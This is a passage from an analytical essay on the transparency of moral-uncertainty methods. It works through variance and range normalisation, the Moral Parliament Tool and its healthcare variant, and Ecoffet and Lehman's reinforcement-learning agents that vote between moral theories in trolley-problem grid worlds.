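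MacAskill and colleagues prefer variance scaling because they want theories to have *equal say*, meaning influence in proportion only to credence. They object that range scaling uses only each theory's highest and lowest scores. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which almost every act is either fine or as wrong as an act can be, and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving ten billion lives down to forcing ten billion people to live in agony. If the two ranges are made equal, a lie on the first theory is as bad as the agony of ten billion people on the second, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. Variance scaling gives the absolutist theory less influence, because scores that cluster at the top and bottom have a large standard deviation for their range.

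There are also two more formal arguments for equalising variance. The first starts with a theory that scores all options the same and so has no influence on any choice. It measures any other theory's influence by its distance from that flat pattern. If you plot a theory's scores as a point, with one axis for each option, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second argument measures a theory's influence by how much a small rise in credence in it improves the decision by the theory's own standards. Equalising that quantity also leads to variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, find that other reasonable assumptions lead to range scaling or to one of two further measures of spread. They tentatively favour variance because it is the only method that both arguments can support.

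MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory can't be treated unfairly the way a person can. They defend giving theories equal say only as a way to avoid bias when there is no fact about how two theories compare. But if there is no such fact, the people affected can't expect either theory to explain the exchange rate.

### One clinic, two verdicts

Suppose a clinic has promised a patient an expensive treatment, and its doctors have since learned that the treatment will not help her. The clinic can pay for it anyway (A), vaccinate children in the north of the town (B), vaccinate slightly fewer children in the south (C), or leave the money in the bank (D). Its board has a credence of 0.51 in utilitarianism and 0.49 in a duty-based theory whose only rule is to keep promises.

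| | Credence | A: treatment | B: north | C: south | D: bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.51 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Promise-keeping | 0.49 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The board publishes this table. Here are the totals after each kind of scaling:

| | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0 | B |
| Variance | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0 | A |
| Variance, without D | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.02 | not available | B |

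With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the clinic vaccinates the north under range scaling and pays for the useless treatment under variance scaling. Now suppose a new regulation forbids clinics to carry money over, which rules out D. No option scores lower than D on either theory, and nobody was going to choose it. Yet with D gone and the credences unchanged, the clinic vaccinates the north under variance scaling too.

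The verdict changes because D affects the spread of each theory's scores. The promise-keeping theory gives one option a 10 and the rest zero, so adding another zero lowers the standard deviation and makes the 10 larger after the division. With D on the list, the standard deviation is 4.33 and the 10 becomes 2.31. Utilitarianism has two high scores and two low ones, which gives a standard deviation of 4.76, so its 10 becomes only 2.10. Without D, the promise-keeping 10 falls to 2.12 and the utilitarian 10 rises to 2.22. Utilitarianism's slightly higher credence is then enough to decide the verdict.

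Like variance, the two other measures of spread that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss favour A when D is on the list and B when it isn't. D doesn't affect the result under range scaling, but a fifth option could. Suppose the clinic could also give the money to a campaign against vaccination, which scored −10 on utilitarianism and 0 on promise-keeping. This would double the utilitarian range and so halve the value of each utilitarian point, and the clinic would choose A. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no rescaling method can stop irrelevant options from mattering unless it always follows one theory or sometimes overrides what all the theories agree on.

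### What the clinic could tell a parent

A mother in the north whose child catches measles after the clinic chooses A would probably conclude that the clinic made a mistake if she had only the first table. The clinic has more credence in utilitarianism, each theory's top option scores 10, and 0.51 times 10 is more than 0.49 times 10.

If the clinic adds that it used variance scaling, a friend with a spreadsheet can reproduce the result, and the procedure passes the tests of disclosure and traceability. It does badly on intelligibility, because the clinic could not honestly explain the result without mentioning the bank, and no one believes that a promise matters more because the money could have sat in an account. With D on the list, the clinic treated breaking the promise, if promise-keeping is the right theory, as 10% worse than losing the northern vaccinations, if utilitarianism is right.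 Without D, it would have treated breaking the promise as about 5% less serious than losing the vaccinations.

Publishing the method helps the mother, mostly by exposing a flaw in it that gives her a strong objection. She would not have found the flaw in the credences, and she might not have recognised it from the term "variance normalisation" without help.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar case in which the loser is easy to identify. Jason has to hire one of three applicants: a single mother with no other prospects, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young black man from a poor background who has other work options. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them in that order. He has another 30% in a theory that counts only qualifications and ranks the graduate first, the young man second and the single mother last. The remaining 40% is in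 a consequentialist theory that ranks the young man first, the single mother second and the graduate last. For each theory, the Borda count, a voting rule, gives an applicant one point per rival ranked below them, multiplied by Jason's credence in that theory. The single mother gets 100, the graduate 90 and the young man 110, so the young man gets the job. If the single mother withdraws, he loses the job to the graduate by 60 to 40, even though she wasn't going to get it.

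MacAskill and colleagues admit that they don't know how serious this objection is. They point out that theories can't misreport their preferences, as rules of this kind encourage voters to do in elections. But the people who draw up the list of options can still manipulate the result. A board that wanted to pay for the treatment could get that verdict by adding "leave the money in the bank" to the list.

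One remedy is to give each option a size. Dividing "vaccinate the north" into "vaccinate the north on Monday" and "vaccinate the north on Tuesday" would then split its size between the two and leave the result unchanged. MacAskill and colleagues adopt this remedy, which solves the problem of duplicates but not the problem of D, because D is a separate option. The totals above treat all four options as equally large. If D made up less than about 14% of the whole, and the other three options shared the rest equally, B would win even with D on the list. The clinic would therefore also have to publish and defend the size it gives to "leave the money in the bank".

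A more thorough remedy is to fix the scale once, across every decision the clinic might face, so that removing an option from one list has no effect. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer this, partly because scaling within each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also want the scale to reflect that a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. But the calculation requires the decision-maker's prior probability of facing each possible set of options. They concede that their method would be much harder to use, and say they are describing what makes a decision correct, not how to reach one. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose scaling within each decision, largely because people can do it. Someone affected by the decision can check that calculation, but she probably can't check the one that would stop an irrelevant option from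 deciding her case.

### The reply that every trade-off has a rate

Defenders can answer that an exchange rate is unavoidable, because anyone who gives up some of what one theory favours to get more of what another favours has traded them at some rate, even if she has never worked it out. A board that talked the matter over and paid for the treatment would also have put the promise above the vaccinations, but the mother would have had no figure to object to.

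Hänni and Popper, in what is still a draft, make this argument precise with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. They assume that each theory ranks all the options consistently, including gambles between them, and that the decision-maker's own ranking is consistent too. They also assume that if every theory rates one gamble at least as highly as another, so does she. It follows that her choices are the same as if she were maximising

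U = c₀ + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + cₙuₙ

where the *u*'s are the theories' scores and c₁ to cₙ are fixed weights, none of them negative. She needn't have done any such sum, because the theorem is about what she chooses and not how she gets there. Even someone who follows a single favourite theory fits the formula, with a weight of 1 on that theory and 0 on the rest.

In expected choiceworthiness, each of these weights is a credence multiplied by a scaling factor. The same decisions can come from a high credence and a small factor or from a low credence and a large one. A clinic that publishes only its credences therefore omits the scaling factors needed to calculate the weights. The weights that decided the clinic's case, when applied to the scores out of ten, were about 0.49 for utilitarianism and 0.51 for promise-keeping, the reverse of what the board announced. Without D, they would have been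 0.52 and 0.48.

The theorem also requires the weights to stay the same from one decision to the next. Hänni and Popper use this requirement against a form of bargaining between theories, but it counts just as much against variance scaling within each decision. With fixed weights, removing D from the list could not change the best option from A to B.

This supports the defenders only in part. Anyone who trades consistently does have a rate, and stating it is a gain. But real boards are often inconsistent, and then they may have no single rate to reveal. When such a board writes one down, it is making a new commitment, perhaps a better one, rather than disclosing a rate it already had. Theories with absolute prohibitions also fit the assumptions badly, because they may rule out any gamble on a forbidden act, however good the prize. The gain also depends on what the clinic states. The mother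 can argue with "We treated breaking this promise as 10% worse than leaving these children unvaccinated" because it is a moral claim, whereas "We normalised by variance" only describes a method.

### Where the credences come from

The clinic's choice is very sensitive to the 0.51 credence in utilitarianism. With variance scaling and all four options, A wins only while that credence stays below about 0.524. Raising it by one and a half percentage points would have sent the vaccine north, and nobody can justify a degree of belief in utilitarianism that exactly. A board that was honest about its doubts might publish a range such as 0.45 to 0.55, but then A would win at the low end and B at the high end.

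MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be reasonably unsure about morality, but they don't discuss how much credence any particular theory deserves. They also leave open whether the formula should use the credences people actually have or the ones they ought to have. These open questions also affect other procedures that start from credences, such as the moral parliament of Newberry and Ord (2021).

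The question is more pressing for a machine, which has no moral convictions until somebody supplies them. Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 that designers respond to moral disagreement by making machines uncertain about morality. In their editors' introduction, *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge explain that he adopts MacAskill's approach, in which the theories vote on the options and the credence in each theory affects its vote. If the machine used the Borda count, it would have Jason's problem with applicants who withdraw.

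Bogosian considers the objection that people who disagree about morality will also disagree about the credences, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. He admits that there will be some errors but sees no alternative. Boddington and colleagues reply that keeping a human in the loop is a familiar alternative. That would give the people affected somebody to question, although the human would still have to weigh the theories, perhaps without saying how. Boddington and colleagues also suspect that a procedure for choosing between theories is really political, since it decides between the claims of people who hold different views. And they think the mathematical approach comes more easily to consequentialists, who are more willing to compromise than absolutists are. This last point applies to the clinic's table, where a believer in absolute duties might object to the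 10 for keeping the promise, whatever she thought of the 0.49.

The weights could also come from data. The clinic could ask townspeople to choose between pairs of budgets, some of which would let it keep more promises to patients and others vaccinate more children. A statistician could then sort the people into a few groups with similar priorities. Each group would represent a moral theory, and its share of the town would serve as the credence in that theory.

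This would give the weights a source that outsiders can check, which the board's 0.51 lacks. But like FROBO's weights, they would be population shares rather than degrees of belief, so they would suit the formula's original purpose less well than the political reading that Boddington and colleagues suggest.

The problem of scale would also remain. Choices between budgets might show how each group ranks them, but the clinic would still have to decide how much a loss to one group counts against a loss to another. So the mother in the north could read every group's share and still not know which budget the clinic would choose.

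## The Moral Parliament Tool: full disclosure with many settings

Supporters of the moral parliament hope to avoid setting an exchange rate between moral theories. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Nobody has to convert utilitarian points into Kantian ones, just as a real parliament doesn't have to measure how strongly each member feels before counting the votes.

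### From a metaphor to a voting rule

According to Newberry and Ord, Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. In a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom called it "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it was "a bit under-determined". Newberry and Ord gave the first formal account in 2021, in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They still describe a family of procedures, because the result depends on how the delegates vote and what they vote on.

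Newberry and Ord prefer "proportional chances voting". Each delegate casts one vote, and an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a small party might then get its way, so the large parties have a reason to offer it a compromise beforehand. To avoid a lottery picking an option that hardly any delegate supports, they have the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide, and then choose the option with the most votes. This does no harm to imaginary delegates, but a hospital whose delegates stood for real patients could not publish its rule and also rely on the patients not knowing it.

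In Newberry and Ord's main example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. The theory she has most credence in recommends the pork pie, because she would enjoy it most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. They think her parliament would settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

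That dinner is sensible and Kira could explain it to anyone, so this parliament does well on intelligibility. It does badly on traceability because Newberry and Ord reach the result by imagining how the negotiation would go. They concede that the example lacks the detail for a formal verdict, and someone who imagined more stubborn delegates could get a different meal.

The agenda can matter as well. Suppose three theories each have a third of the seats and rank options A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Whoever chooses which two options come to a vote can therefore choose the winner.

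### Building a parliament in software

A computer program needs exact rules for what Newberry and Ord could leave as an imagined conversation. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, released its Moral Parliament Tool in July 2024. Anyone can use it online to divide a budget among charitable projects. One of its stated purposes is to make conversations about moral uncertainty more transparent.

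The user begins with worldviews, each of which combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk. The tool describes a worldview under five headings: which creatures matter, whether future people count as much as present ones, whether creating good things matters as much as preventing bad ones, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. Each item under a heading gets a number from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance).

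Each of the tool's 19 hypothetical projects has numbers that correspond to those of a worldview. A project might deliver 90% of its benefits to humans and 10% to birds and mammals. Each project also has a *scale*, which is the amount of good it would probably do if it succeeded, as judged by someone who valued everything it did. The tool scores how strongly a worldview supports a project by combining the worldview's numbers with the share of the project's benefits going to each group, the project's scale, and its chances of failing or backfiring.

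Next, the user fills the seats. Someone equally confident in Kantianism and common-sense morality might appoint ten delegates for each. Finally, the user picks a method for turning the delegates' scores into a budget.

Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains the settings specific to each method. In approval voting, a delegate approves any division of the money that gives her at least 80% of the value of her ideal division, though users can change this threshold. In ranked choice voting and the Borda count, delegates vote on single projects, so one project gets the whole budget. For the other methods, the tool assumes by default that a project's value grows with the square root of its funding. Under that assumption, a delegate who scores one project at 2 and another at 1 would ideally give 80% of the money to the first and 20% to the second. Without it, she would give everything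 to the first.

Two methods divide the budget among worldviews in proportion to their seats. In the "moral marketplace", each worldview's delegates spend their share as they like. Nash bargaining starts from the same division but allows deals that benefit everyone. Suppose two groups of delegates have $100 each. Per $100 spent, the first group values project A at 10, B at 8 and C at 0, while the second values C at 10, B at 8 and A at 0. If each group funds its favourite, each gets 10. If both fund B, each gets 16. If they valued B at only 4, funding it together would give each group 8, so both would do better funding their favourites.

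Rethink Priorities reports that bargains are fairly rare in the tool, partly because each one has to benefit every worldview in the parliament. So the negotiation that set Bostrom's parliament apart from a simple vote makes little difference in the public version. The tool's rules are much easier to check than Kira's dinner, but they leave out most of what made the parliament metaphor attractive.

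### A parliament of effective altruists

The team tried the tool on effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. In a 2019 survey, 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics, 3.5% with deontology and 9.5% with something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that only preventing suffering counts.

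Rethink Priorities gave two-thirds of the seats to various utilitarians, a quarter of them negative utilitarians. The largest blocs counted present and future individuals equally. The other third went to worldviews further from utilitarianism, including a large egalitarian bloc meant to represent people who focus mainly on animals. The survey had no answer called "egalitarian", so the team supplied that part itself. Like FROBO's 0.6, the seats are population shares, because the survey didn't ask how unsure each person was.

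The parliament considered nine projects: three on global health and development (tuberculosis, direct cash transfers and the just treatment of humans), three on animals (legal work for chickens, shrimp welfare and a project called Happier Animals Now), and three on global catastrophes (pandemics, AI and public awareness of existential threats).

| Method | Rule | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | Follow the worldview with the most seats | Strongly favours work on global catastrophes |
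| Expected choiceworthiness | Maximise the weighted sum of scores | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked choice | Eliminate the project with the fewest first choices until one has a majority | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Pick the division that most delegates find good enough | A mixture, with little for standard global health |
| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends its own share | The widest spread |
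| Nash bargaining | The same, plus deals that benefit everyone | Nearly the same as the marketplace |

The delegates and their opinions are the same in every row. Rethink Priorities concludes that no single portfolio is clearly favoured, and that people who are unsure about moral theories now have to be unsure about methods too. As the critics predicted, someone who knew only the survey shares could not tell whether the money would go to a tuberculosis patient or a shrimp farm.

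Facts about the projects can matter as much as the method. The awareness project, the Cassandra Fund, tries to get legislators to pass safety laws. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis project. When the team gave every worldview equal representation, the fund still did badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. After the team raised the fund's scale tenfold, the first two methods favoured it, but approval voting did not.

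Approval voting is less sensitive because a delegate can only approve or disapprove. A delegate who values only people alive today won't change their view of the fund, however large the future becomes, and one who already approved of a division can't approve of it more. This protects the result against a single exaggerated number, but it also hides how strongly delegates prefer an option. If half the delegates find one option acceptable and 45% think another is by far the best, the first option wins.

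Reasonable people could easily disagree tenfold about the fund's scale, because it depends on how long civilisation would last if it survived, how happy people would be, and how much credit the fund should get for saving them. The team says it chose the default scales partly to make each worldview rank the projects in an intuitive order. This weakens the claim that the tool brings hidden judgements into the open. Someone who traces a surprising budget back to its inputs may find a number that the team chose because the ranking looked right, though she would at least know which number to dispute.

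### A Kantian in numbers

Kantians hold that morality consists of universal rules that require respect for the rights of rational beings. The tool represents this view with a delegate that gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. The delegate counts justice and equity but not pleasure and pain, puts avoiding bad outcomes well above producing good ones, and is strongly averse to risk.

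This delegate wants the world to contain as much justice as possible. A Kantian also thinks some ways of bringing about justice are forbidden. Kant's theory rules out, for example, a project that would secure fair trials for thousands of prisoners by framing one innocent official. The coded Kantian would weigh the harm to the official against a very large gain in justice and could well vote for the project, because the five headings describe a project's results but not what it does to people to achieve them.

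Approval voting, at its default setting, also fits duty-based theories poorly. Rethink Priorities suggests that approving an option could stand for judging it permissible. Duty-based theories usually let people choose among many worthwhile charities, so a delegate for such a theory should approve nearly every division of money between honest projects. But by default, the tool's delegate rejects any division that falls short of 80% of her ideal.

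Rethink Priorities is open about much of this. It reports that its researchers spent many hours on the numbers and found it hard to agree, even though the tool was mainly for teaching and the stakes were low. They often found many plausible ways to represent a worldview. They add that duty-based theories may not suit the format, because supporters of these theories may care about permissibility instead of value and might behave differently in a parliament.

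Users can edit the numbers, so someone who thinks that Kantians have duties to animals can replace the zero. That helps people who inspect the settings, but someone who sees only "Kantianism: ten delegates" may think the parliament represents her, even though its Kantians could vote for things she considers absolutely wrong.

### A COVID grant, worked through

In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues propose a later version of the tool as an aid to democratic decisions about vaccines, maternal health and similar questions. They invent six participants with different worldviews and have them consider how a local government should spend a COVID-19 grant, how a country should improve maternal health, and which global health charities a philanthropist should fund. This version offers eight methods.

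Participants state what they value, and experts score how well each project serves those values. Clatterbuck and colleagues separate these tasks to keep participants' factual mistakes out of the result and to reuse one set of moral views for many decisions.

The appendices give all the numbers, so an outsider can work through the COVID case. Worldviews and projects have scores on six dimensions: how well off the beneficiaries are, how old they are, whether they are alive now, whether the change is incremental or systemic, whether the project saves lives or improves them, and whether it promotes autonomy or general well-being.

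One example is the project of supplying antivirals to hospitals, assessed under the worldview called Rule of Rescue, which prioritizes people in immediate danger. Half of the project's benefits go to the worst-off 1% of people (weight 1), 30% to the next 9% (weight 0.4), and 10% to the next 40% (weight 0.1). Multiplying each share by its weight and adding the results gives 0.5 + 0.12 + 0.01, or 0.63. The same calculation for the other five dimensions gives 1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.91 and 1. Multiplying the six numbers gives 0.310.

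Here are all the scores, worked out in the same way:

| | Air filters in schools | Mask mandates | Antivirals | Vaccine research | Vaccine outreach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer | 0.151 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.346 | 0.016 |
| Rule of Rescue | 0.002 | 0.163 | 0.310 | 0.002 | 0.059 |
| Capabilities | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.108 | 0.239 | 0.240 |
| Utilitarian | 0.246 | 0.608 | 0.300 | 0.665 | 0.591 |
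| Libertarian | 0.064 | 0.016 | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.206 |
| Redress past inequalities | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.049 | 0.097 |
| Average | 0.147 | 0.171 | 0.142 | 0.223 | 0.201 |

If returns don't diminish, each participant in the moral marketplace spends a sixth of the grant on a favourite project. Research and outreach each get a third, antivirals and air filters each get a sixth, and masks get nothing. Under expected choiceworthiness, the whole grant goes to research, which has the highest average. Outreach wins the Borda count because every worldview ranks it among its top three. Clatterbuck and colleagues report the same pattern.

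Publishing every input was not quite enough to make the results traceable. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the dimensions as "additive contributors" to a project's value, but only multiplying the six figures fits their reported results, with one exception. Adding them would give a sixth of the marketplace budget to masks and make outreach the choice under expected choiceworthiness. The exception is maximin, which picks the division that the least satisfied worldview likes best. On the multiplied scores, it would put about 64% of the money into outreach, but they report a very even division. The tool may process the scores further for that method.

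The table also shows that equal seats don't bring equal influence. The Utilitarian's top score is 0.665 and Redress's is 0.097, because the Utilitarian gives full weight to nearly everything, while Redress discounts several kinds of benefit and those discounts multiply together. The Utilitarian's mild preference for research over outreach (a gap of 0.074) therefore outweighs Redress's opposite preference (0.048), although outreach is Redress's favourite project and research its least favourite. If each worldview's scores ran from 0 to 1, as in range scaling, the averages would be 0.59 for outreach and 0.44 for research, and the whole grant would go to outreach instead of research.

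A large part of the money would also move if the user switched on diminishing returns. With the square-root setting, expected choiceworthiness gives about 31% to vaccine research, 25% to vaccine outreach, 18% to masks, 13% to air filters and 12% to antivirals. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* likewise reports a slight majority for the two vaccine projects. Masks go from nothing to third place because of an assumption about how quickly money loses its effect.

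The masks example also shows how an explanation in words can go wrong. Masks get nothing in the marketplace because no worldview ranks them first. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it is because no worldview assigns them much utility, but on the figures in the appendices, masks score 0.608 under the Utilitarian worldview, the second-highest score in the table. Part of that score comes from how the projects are coded. A project's shares on each dimension have to add up to 1, and a mandate restricts autonomy, so it scores −0.2 for autonomy and 1.2 for well-being. The Utilitarian worldview gives autonomy no weight and well-being full weight, so restricting people's freedom raises the mandate's score. With a well-being score of 1, masks would score 0.507 under that worldview, less than outreach.

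Defenders of precision can fairly claim this as a success, because nobody could have found such an error in a committee's unrecorded discussion. But finding it took a spreadsheet and some trial and error, which is a lot to ask of a bus passenger who wants to know why the town isn't enforcing masks.

The experts also have to make value judgments. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that "worse off" could mean poorest, sickest or historically marginalised. Whoever scores a project has to choose one meaning, and the choice matters a great deal to a participant who wants to make up for past injustice. Clatterbuck and colleagues also accept that people might not support the projects that the tool infers from their values. They suggest asking bioethicists whether they agree on the scores, and asking participants which methods seem fairest, but they report no such surveys.

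### The donor and the recipient

A donor who uses the original tool can see the effect of every setting and change any she dislikes. The claim about transparency is plausible for her if she understands what she is looking at. In an undated funding proposal, Rethink Priorities says the beta version may be too complex for donors, some of whom may not know the moral principles involved or how to state their credences. Prospective users had told the team that they would like to use the tool to advise donors but found it too complex. Rethink Priorities proposed adding a short quiz, a simpler interface and better documentation.

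Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results* reports new versions of the tool for healthcare, global health charities, animal species and movement-building strategy. In May 2026, the organization launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a model that builds on the parliament to divide them among other charitable funds. It also released Donor Compass, a quiz with four main questions that turns a donor's answers into a suggested allocation. In the announcement, Rethink Priorities argues for explicit figures over intuition in almost the same words as the defenders.

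The new model has more components than the old one. It scores each fund over six time periods and eight attitudes to risk, and it combines worldviews, of which Rethink Priorities counts 14, by up to nine methods. Rethink Priorities confirms that the allocation can be sensitive to whether a user gives any weight to effects more than 500 years away, though using many worldviews can reduce this sensitivity. Its *Donor Compass* advises most donors to accept the organisation's default allocation. Simplifying the tool has therefore meant moving some judgements from donors to the team.

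Publication has led to some scrutiny. One input reduces the value of all work outside AI by 40%, in case advances in AI make that work useless. A reader on a public forum asked where the 40% came from. Marcus Davis, the chief executive, replied that he had informally asked several people, including some at AI laboratories, and then used his own judgement to choose the figure. He called it an approximation that he would like to replace with a formal survey or expert panel, and said that even a 90% discount would not direct much more money to AI. Simply repeating the calculation, which the critics would expect, would have told the reader much less. Other readers argued that the quiz had no option for people who think shrimp matter a little, but far less than its lowest setting above zero. Davis said the team might need to revise the simplification.

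These readers knew the subject well, and they were arguing about where donors' money should go. Most of those affected are not among them. They include tuberculosis patients, families who would have received cash, children exposed to lead, and animals and future people, who can't object to anything. A family that misses out on a cash transfer is several steps away from the parliament, because the donor gives to a pooled fund, which gives to another fund, which gives to a charity. Even if the family knew every weight, it would not know whom to ask. Influence also depends on wealth, since donors who give more than $500,000 to the Cross-Cause Fund may submit their own allocation.

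There seems to be no published test of whether users understand the results of the parliament's 2025 or 2026 versions. Davis says that feedback from initial testers led the team to simplify Donor Compass, but he doesn't say who they were or what they had misunderstood. Testing donors would show whether they can follow the consequences of their own weights, but checking whether recipients can follow the consequences of someone else's weights would require a separate test with patients or households.

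## Artificial agents in which moral theories vote

Anyone with a spreadsheet can recompute most of the Moral Parliament Tool's budgets, because the delegates follow fixed rules. Recomputing the results is much harder when the delegates learn how to vote. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) built an early system of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

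Each moral theory in their system is a reward function that scores every action in every situation. The credences stay fixed and may come from the designer's own beliefs or from a survey of people with a stake in the system. As with FROBO's 0.6, a reader would have to ask which source was used.

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the system in grid worlds, simple simulations on a few squares, based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one person instead. Utilitarianism loses a point for each person harmed. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it loses a point if the agent uses the switch and nothing if the agent stands by. In a second version, the side track holds two people, and the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing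 a large man in front of it:

| | Push the man | Switch (hits 2) | Do nothing (hits X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

### Votes on a budget

The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget of votes. At each step, a small neural network for each theory casts votes for or against the available actions. The system multiplies these votes by the theory's credence, carries out the action with the highest total, and deducts the votes each network used from its theory's budget. The networks train against each other, each learning to maximize its own theory's reward. Ideally, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no network could do better by changing only its own votes.

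This avoids the need for a shared unit, because the system adds votes, not scores. But it encourages tactical voting. When there is only one decision, a network gains nothing by saving votes, so each casts all its votes for the action its theory ranks highest. The theory with the higher credence then wins, however many people are on the track. With 51% credence in deontology, the agent lets the trolley hit ten people rather than steer it into one. Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw *Stakes Insensitivity*.

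The other flaw is called *No Compromise*. In the second version of the problem, switching is the obvious middle course when X is large, since it harms far fewer people than doing nothing and is much less bad by deontology's standards than pushing the man. But neither network votes for it, because it isn't the best option under either theory. Apart from minor glitches, the trained agent either pushed the man or did nothing.

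A careful reader could deduce both flaws from the rule, but the results of two further experiments would have been harder to foresee. In one, the agent faced two trolley problems in a row on a single budget of votes, without information about how many people the second would involve. It now took some account of the stakes, because the networks saved votes for the second problem when the first was minor. In the other, Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks without fixed opponents, so a network might face utilitarianism, deontology or an invented theory that ranked switching as the worst option. When they then tested utilitarianism against deontology, the agent sometimes chose the compromise, even though the credences, scores and voting rule were the same as before. To predict that choice, a person on the side track would have had to know which theories the networks had trained against.

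Even the phrase "influence in proportion to credence" can be read in two ways. Ecoffet and Lehman multiply a theory's votes by its credence, but a designer could instead make its budget proportional to its credence. Suppose a vote uses up budget equal to the square of its size. If the designer has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, the theories can cast votes of 0.77 and 0.63, and utilitarianism wins. If she then divides deontology into two slightly different versions that agree about this case, and gives each 20%, each can cast a vote of about 0.45. Their combined vote is 0.89, so deontology wins. Ecoffet and Lehman chose their version of the rule to avoid this.

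### Votes that follow the scores

Their second method, variance voting, rules out tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its scores. In situation *s*, the agent takes the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score that the theory can expect from the action and everything that follows it, μᵢ(s) is the average of those totals over the available actions, and σᵢ is the typical spread of the theory's totals. This is the variance scaling that MacAskill and colleagues favour, extended to a series of decisions. The agent estimates the spread from the situations it meets, so σᵢ is not a number that the designer can type in.

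Qᵢ also depends on how the agent learns. In a third version of the trolley problem, the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man. A standard learning method assumes, for each theory, that the theory will choose the agent's next action. Agents trained this way often lied to the guard and then left the man alone. Utilitarianism voted for the lie on the assumption that the push would follow, but deontology outvoted it at the next step, so the lie did nobody any good. Ecoffet and Lehman's own algorithm bases each total on what the agent will actually do next, which almost eliminates the pointless lie.

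Variance voting did better than Nash voting in the first two versions. The agent switched more readily as X grew, and it chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. But the exact point at which it switches depends on its training. Reduce the first version to a single choice between switching and doing nothing, with credences of 0.5 each. In training, X was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. On those figures, the formula favours switching once X is above about 6.2. If X had ranged from 1 to 100, the utilitarian spread would have been much larger, and the agent would have switched only above about 58. So one agent would save ten people and the other would let the trolley hit them, with the same credences, the same scores for the case and the same formula. (The thresholds in the grid world will differ, because the spread also covers the agent's other moves.)

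An option that nobody wants can have a similar effect, as the clinic's bank account did. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action, which scored −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases where it had previously switched, it now did nothing. In the single-choice calculation, utilitarianism needs about 37% credence for the agent to save ten people without doomsday and about 78% with it. Deleting options that every theory rejects would work here, but doomsday would have to stay if a third theory favoured it, even one with a tiny credence. Nash voting doesn't have this problem. In slides for a conference talk, Lehman and Ecoffet present the two methods as opposites, with Nash voting passing on irrelevant options but failing on stakes and compromise, and variance voting doing the reverse.

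### Reading the rule and running the agent

Some facts about these agents can be established without an experiment. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, once training has converged, variance voting never picks an action if another action scores at least as high under every theory and higher under at least one. Anyone who knows the formula can also predict that a doomsday option will weaken utilitarianism's vote. But someone has to run the agent to learn what it will do to five people on a track at a credence of 0.45.

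An expert can test this design easily, because the agent takes the credences as an input and a tester can change them without retraining it. Ecoffet and Lehman ran 300 credence settings against 300 values of X, or 90,000 trials for each plot, and published the code. No human decision-maker could go through such a test, which is the defenders' one-input test on a large scale. Ecoffet and Lehman used it to find many of the problems with their own methods.

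The neat plots make their results look more solid than they are. They trained each version only once. Nash voting often failed to settle, and in the experiment that combined two trolley problems in a row with the option of pushing the man, they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed. For unstable experiments, the main text shows the plot they subjectively judged most representative of the equilibrium. An appendix contains all 20 plots from each of those runs, so readers can at least check the choice.

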